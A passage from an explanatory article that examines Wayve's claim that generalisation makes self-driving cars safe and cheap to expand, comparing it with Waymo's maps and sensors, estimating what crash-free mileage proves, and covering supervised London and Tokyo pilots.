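Even a Californian figure for Wayve would need careful interpretation, because the department says it does not design the reports for comparing companies. It has proposed replacing the reports with other measures, including a count of hard braking during tests. That count would include jolts like those Chan and Edmunds describe, but only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. It would exclude roads like the one in London where the Associated Press' car was doing 19 mph, just under the speed limit.

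## Whether generalisation makes the cars safe and easy to expand

Kendall claims that generalisation makes a car safe and makes it cheap to take to new cities. Both claims still rest largely on argument, because no outsider has measured how often Wayve's cars need help.

### The safety argument

Kendall set out the safety argument in his late-2025 interview with Sequoia Capital. It has two premises and a conclusion:

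1. Every drive brings something the car has not met before.
2. No set of training data can contain everything the car will meet.
3. To be safe, a car therefore has to handle things it has never seen.

He treats the second premise as a matter of cost. He said that with unlimited data, a driving model would be little more than a lookup table, but that collecting that much data is not economically or technically feasible.

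Both premises are easy to accept, because unusual things combine. Kendall describes a corner case as a couple of edge cases coming together. Suppose there are 100 unusual features, such as a broken traffic light or a horse, and each appears independently at one junction in 1,000. A given pair then appears at one junction in a million, but there are 4,950 possible pairs, so some pair appears at about one junction in 200. A car that crosses 200 junctions a day would meet a combination about once a day, and most of the combinations it met would be new to it for years.

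The conclusion is that safety requires generalisation, but generalisation alone does not make a car safe. A car may reason well about a man unrolling a carpet and still misread one ordinary red light in 100,000. A fleet of a thousand taxis could encounter that many red lights in a day.

A company can also limit the unfamiliar situations its cars face by restricting where they drive themselves. Popa (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*, contrasts Wayve's software with Drive Pilot, a system that Mercedes already sells. Drive Pilot works at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway, behind another vehicle and above 4°C. Within those limits, the driver may look away. Although Drive Pilot hardly generalises, it takes over more of the driver's responsibility than Wayve's software, which will help Mercedes drivers across whole cities but require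 them to keep watching the road.

Restricting where a self-driving car operates can't prevent every unfamiliar situation, since a mattress can fall off a lorry on any motorway. The car always needs some ability to handle things it hasn't seen before, but how much depends on where it drives.

Wayve's demonstrations also test how its cars handle unfamiliar streets, but handling rare dangerous events matters most for safety. A car in a new city meets unfamiliar streets every few minutes, while a child running out from behind a bus is rare in any city, including those in the training data. If one kind of dangerous event happens once every 100,000 km, a car that drives 2,900 km in a city, the average on Wayve's 2025 tour, has about a 3 per cent chance of meeting it there. Over the whole tour of 1.45 million km, Wayve's cars would have met 14 or 15 such events, each with a supervisor ready to take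 over.

The two abilities may still be related. A model trained on varied data could learn something general about how people move, which would help it with both new streets and emergencies. Wayve could check this by testing whether the models that perform best in new cities also perform best in simulated emergencies.

### Safety cases, sensors and rules

Kendall said Wayve has to design a system that can support a safety case, because it "can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He told Sequoia that "loads" of corner cases still gave the cars trouble.

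Dickmann doubted that a company could easily build a safety case for an opaque model, and Nissan, a Wayve customer, has a similar worry. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that Wayve's system was the "most advanced" but that it was hard to see how it makes decisions, Claims Journal reports. Kendall answers that engineers now have good tools for understanding neural networks, and that it is naive to expect to trace a complex machine's behaviour to a single line of code. He suggests that regulators could ask a system like Lingo, a Wayve model that can drive and answer questions about the road, to explain its driving. But those explanations would need testing, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on its driving.

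Kendall also lists measurement among the remaining research problems, including building a simulator that matches the real world closely enough. This concession is significant because a safety case has to rely on simulation for events too rare or dangerous to test on the road.

Kendall says that cameras alone can reach human-level driving, but that preventing some accidents requires perception beyond vision. Radar and lidar are one way to provide it. He claims that cars with all three sensors could "eliminate all accidents", and that human error causes 95 per cent or more of accidents today. Even if that percentage is right, it leaves out the new mistakes that software would make, such as braking for the moon, which the Tesla in the 2021 clip tried to do.

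Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, makes a stronger claim about sensors. It calls the combination of cameras, lidar and radar "indispensable" for driverless cars at scale. Cameras read signs and the colours of lights, lidar measures shapes in 3D, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

Waymo agrees with Wayve on many other points. It has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, and it criticises "brittle human priors", the assumptions that engineers built into older systems. But it objects to a pure end-to-end design, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because engineers can't easily tell how such a network reaches a decision. Waymo therefore adds a separate validation layer in the car, which checks every path the driving system proposes against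 physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision.

Kendall said of such hybrids that combining rules with a learned system often brings "the worst of both worlds", or just adds cost and complexity. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice-president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in situations its developers didn't foresee. He said human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next.

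Some checks are more brittle than others, depending on what they forbid. A rule against crossing a solid line would block the correct path around a trench at roadworks, whereas a rule against hitting a solid object would rarely block a correct path. Waymo's layer covers both traffic laws and physical limits, though Waymo says it uses AI as well as a fixed list of rules.

Wayve accepts some checks. In its 2021 position paper, it allowed for a simpler system that could stop the car, and its current software identifies safe paths on a live map of the traffic. The two companies still disagree, mostly about how much of the check engineers should write by hand, and neither has published a test that would settle it.

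Independent experts have not said that Wayve's approach is safer than others. Khastgir, the Warwick researcher, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy, but added, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University called Wayve's way of handling unusual situations one of several that might succeed. He expects that deploying driverless systems safely across the US will take at least a decade.

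### How far a crash-free record goes

Driving statistics could replace some of this argument. Wayve reported more than 10,000 hours of driving for the first part of its 2025 tour. If the cars averaged 30 km/h, close to the full tour's average of about 31 km/h, they drove more than 300,000 km.

Suppose the cars had no crashes in that distance. If crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of having none in d kilometres is e^(−λd). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

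e^(−λd) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/d ≈ 3/d

For 300,000 km, the upper bound on the crash rate is one per 100,000 km. The true rate could be far lower, but the record would be too short to show it.

Human drivers crash less often than that. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated about 6.1 million police-reported crashes for 2023, when Americans drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles, or one crash per 850,000 km. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so the average vehicle is in one about every 500,000 km. The bound for Wayve would be about five times the human rate. Ruling out a rate higher than the human one would take 1.5 million km without a crash, slightly more than the whole tour.

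This comparison is rough. City streets have more crashes per kilometre than motorways, so a fair benchmark for Wayve's mostly urban driving would be less demanding. Police records also miss many minor crashes. Death rates are much harder to measure. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the same method would require about 250 million miles without a death.

A more serious problem is that Wayve's cars had supervisors, who may have prevented crashes. A clean record would therefore reflect the software and the supervisors together. To estimate how the software would perform alone, Wayve would need to know how often supervisors took over and how many of those takeovers prevented a crash.

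If a supervisor took over every 500 km and one takeover in 100 prevented a crash, there would be 600 takeovers and six prevented crashes over 300,000 km. The cars would have no crashes on record, but without supervisors they would have crashed about every 50,000 km, ten times as often as human drivers. Engineers can't judge safety from the intervention rate alone either, because many takeovers are only precautions. They have to replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it.

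Waymo makes a related objection to relying on supervised driving. It says a human supervisor may unconsciously smooth over situations that a driverless car would have to resolve, and it calls improving a driver-assistance system until the system can drive alone "a false summit". Waymo has a commercial reason to argue this, since it has far more driverless experience than its rivals, but the objection applies directly to Wayve's plan to move from driver assistance to driverless cars with the same carmakers.

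Generalisation could reduce the driving needed to prove that the cars are safe. If every city needed its own 1.5 million km of evidence, 500 cities would need 750 million km. If Wayve could show that its cars were equally safe everywhere, a kilometre driven in Tokyo would count towards the evidence for London. Kendall claims that safety scores are almost uniform across countries, which would matter a great deal if Wayve published the scores.

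### The case for cheap expansion

Kendall argues that expansion is cheap because Wayve doesn't have to map each city, can spread the cost of one large model over many carmakers, and needs less new data for each new market than for the last. Wayve's published figures aren't enough to check the claim about data, but it has driven in some cities with little or no local data, which supports the general idea.

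Doing without a map saves the work of making one, but it is less clear how much this reduces the cost of opening a driverless service. Waymo says it uses maps to "jump-start" its validation, so that it can offer driverless rides from the first trip. It treats the map as one more input alongside the sensors, especially useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. A company without a map may need more evidence from other sources that its car is ready.

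Waymo offered paid rides in about a dozen cities in July 2026, after more than a decade of development, according to Claims Journal. Wayve had tested in more than 500. The two counts measure different things, because nearly all of Wayve's 500 are cities where it only tested, and Waymo's count leaves out cities of that kind.

To illustrate the argument about shared costs, suppose the base model costs £99 million and adapting it to a carmaker's vehicle costs £1 million, which matches Kendall's figure of 99 per cent. Supplying ten carmakers would then cost £109 million, or about £11 million each, compared with £100 million each for separate systems. Kendall also points out that Tesla makes only a couple of million of the roughly 90 million cars built worldwide each year, so there are plenty of possible customers.

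Training is only part of putting the software in a car that people can buy, though. Kendall says Wayve can get a manufacturer's vehicle driving within a couple of months. The rest can take much longer. Popa reports that Wayve opened its hub near Stuttgart in March 2025, in search of German partners, and signed with Mercedes 18 months later. The cars may take up to two more years. The companies had to fit the software to Mercedes' hardware, operating system and map interfaces, and each carmaker will need some work of this kind.

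The argument that expansion is cheap is strongest for driver assistance, because the car's owner supervises it for free. A robotaxi company has to pay supervisors until it can show that the car is safe without them. Until then, each new city increases its wage bill as well as its fare income, even if the city needs little mapping or data.

### From driving in London to running a service there

Wayve drove in London for years before carrying a paying passenger there. The last steps mostly involved licences and operations. Ingham (2026) reports in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had granted the cars private hire licences by early August 2026. Rides began on 3 September. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for a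 one-year supervised trial.

In London, Uber may offer one of Wayve's cars to anyone who orders an ordinary ride, at no extra cost, and the passenger can switch to a conventional car before the Wayve car arrives. Wayve says passengers can travel anywhere in the city except to and from the airports. Generalisation helps it cover an area that is large for a new autonomous service. But each car still carries a licensed driver who is legally responsible for the journey, so the service saves no wages.

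Fifteen cars will also produce evidence slowly. If each drives 200 km a day for a year, the fleet will cover about 1.1 million supervised km, short of the 1.5 million crash-free km in the calculation above.

The permit route that would allow trials without a driver has been open since 15 May 2026, when part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 came into force. According to Popa, no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London by 4 September. There were no public reports by early December that this had changed.

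Kendall declined to estimate when regulators would allow a wider service, and analysts told The New York Times that it might not happen until 2027 or 2028. Shihao Fu, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx, said that politics could slow deployment even if the technology was ready, since London has more than 120,000 taxi and private hire drivers. Better generalisation would not remove that political obstacle. Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu are also testing in London, so Wayve will probably face competition there once the rules allow driverless rides.

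### The planned Tokyo pilot

Wayve, Uber and Nissan agreed in March 2026 to develop a robotaxi service in Japan. Columbia Gorge News (2026) reported that they planned to start a pilot in Tokyo by late 2026, subject to official approval, with a trained safety operator in each car. In September, Wayve still intended to start by the end of the year, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026). There were no public reports by early December that the pilot had begun.

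The pilot will use Nissan Leafs, and Uber has hired a local taxi company, Hinomaru Kotsu, to look after them. Just Auto (2026) reports that the taxi company's work will include cleaning, charging, inspections and running the depot. A self-driving taxi service needs this work done in every city, whether or not its cars use a map.

Tokyo also allows a rare comparison with Waymo, because both companies started there at about the same time. Waymo and its Japanese partners began road trials in seven of the city's wards in April 2025, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. Wayve first drove in Tokyo about a month later, by Kendall's account. Waymo's test cars still had drivers on board in September 2026, but the partners aim to launch a driverless service in 2027 and eventually run around 100 vehicles. *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations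 in Japan* (2026) reports that Toyota has since announced it will build electric cars with Waymo's system for driverless taxis in Japan in 2027.

In Tokyo, Wayve was preparing a supervised pilot while Waymo was preparing to remove the driver. If mapping were the main obstacle to opening a new city, Wayve should be well ahead there by now. But Waymo has more money and driverless experience, which could outweigh the cost of its maps, and either company could miss its date.
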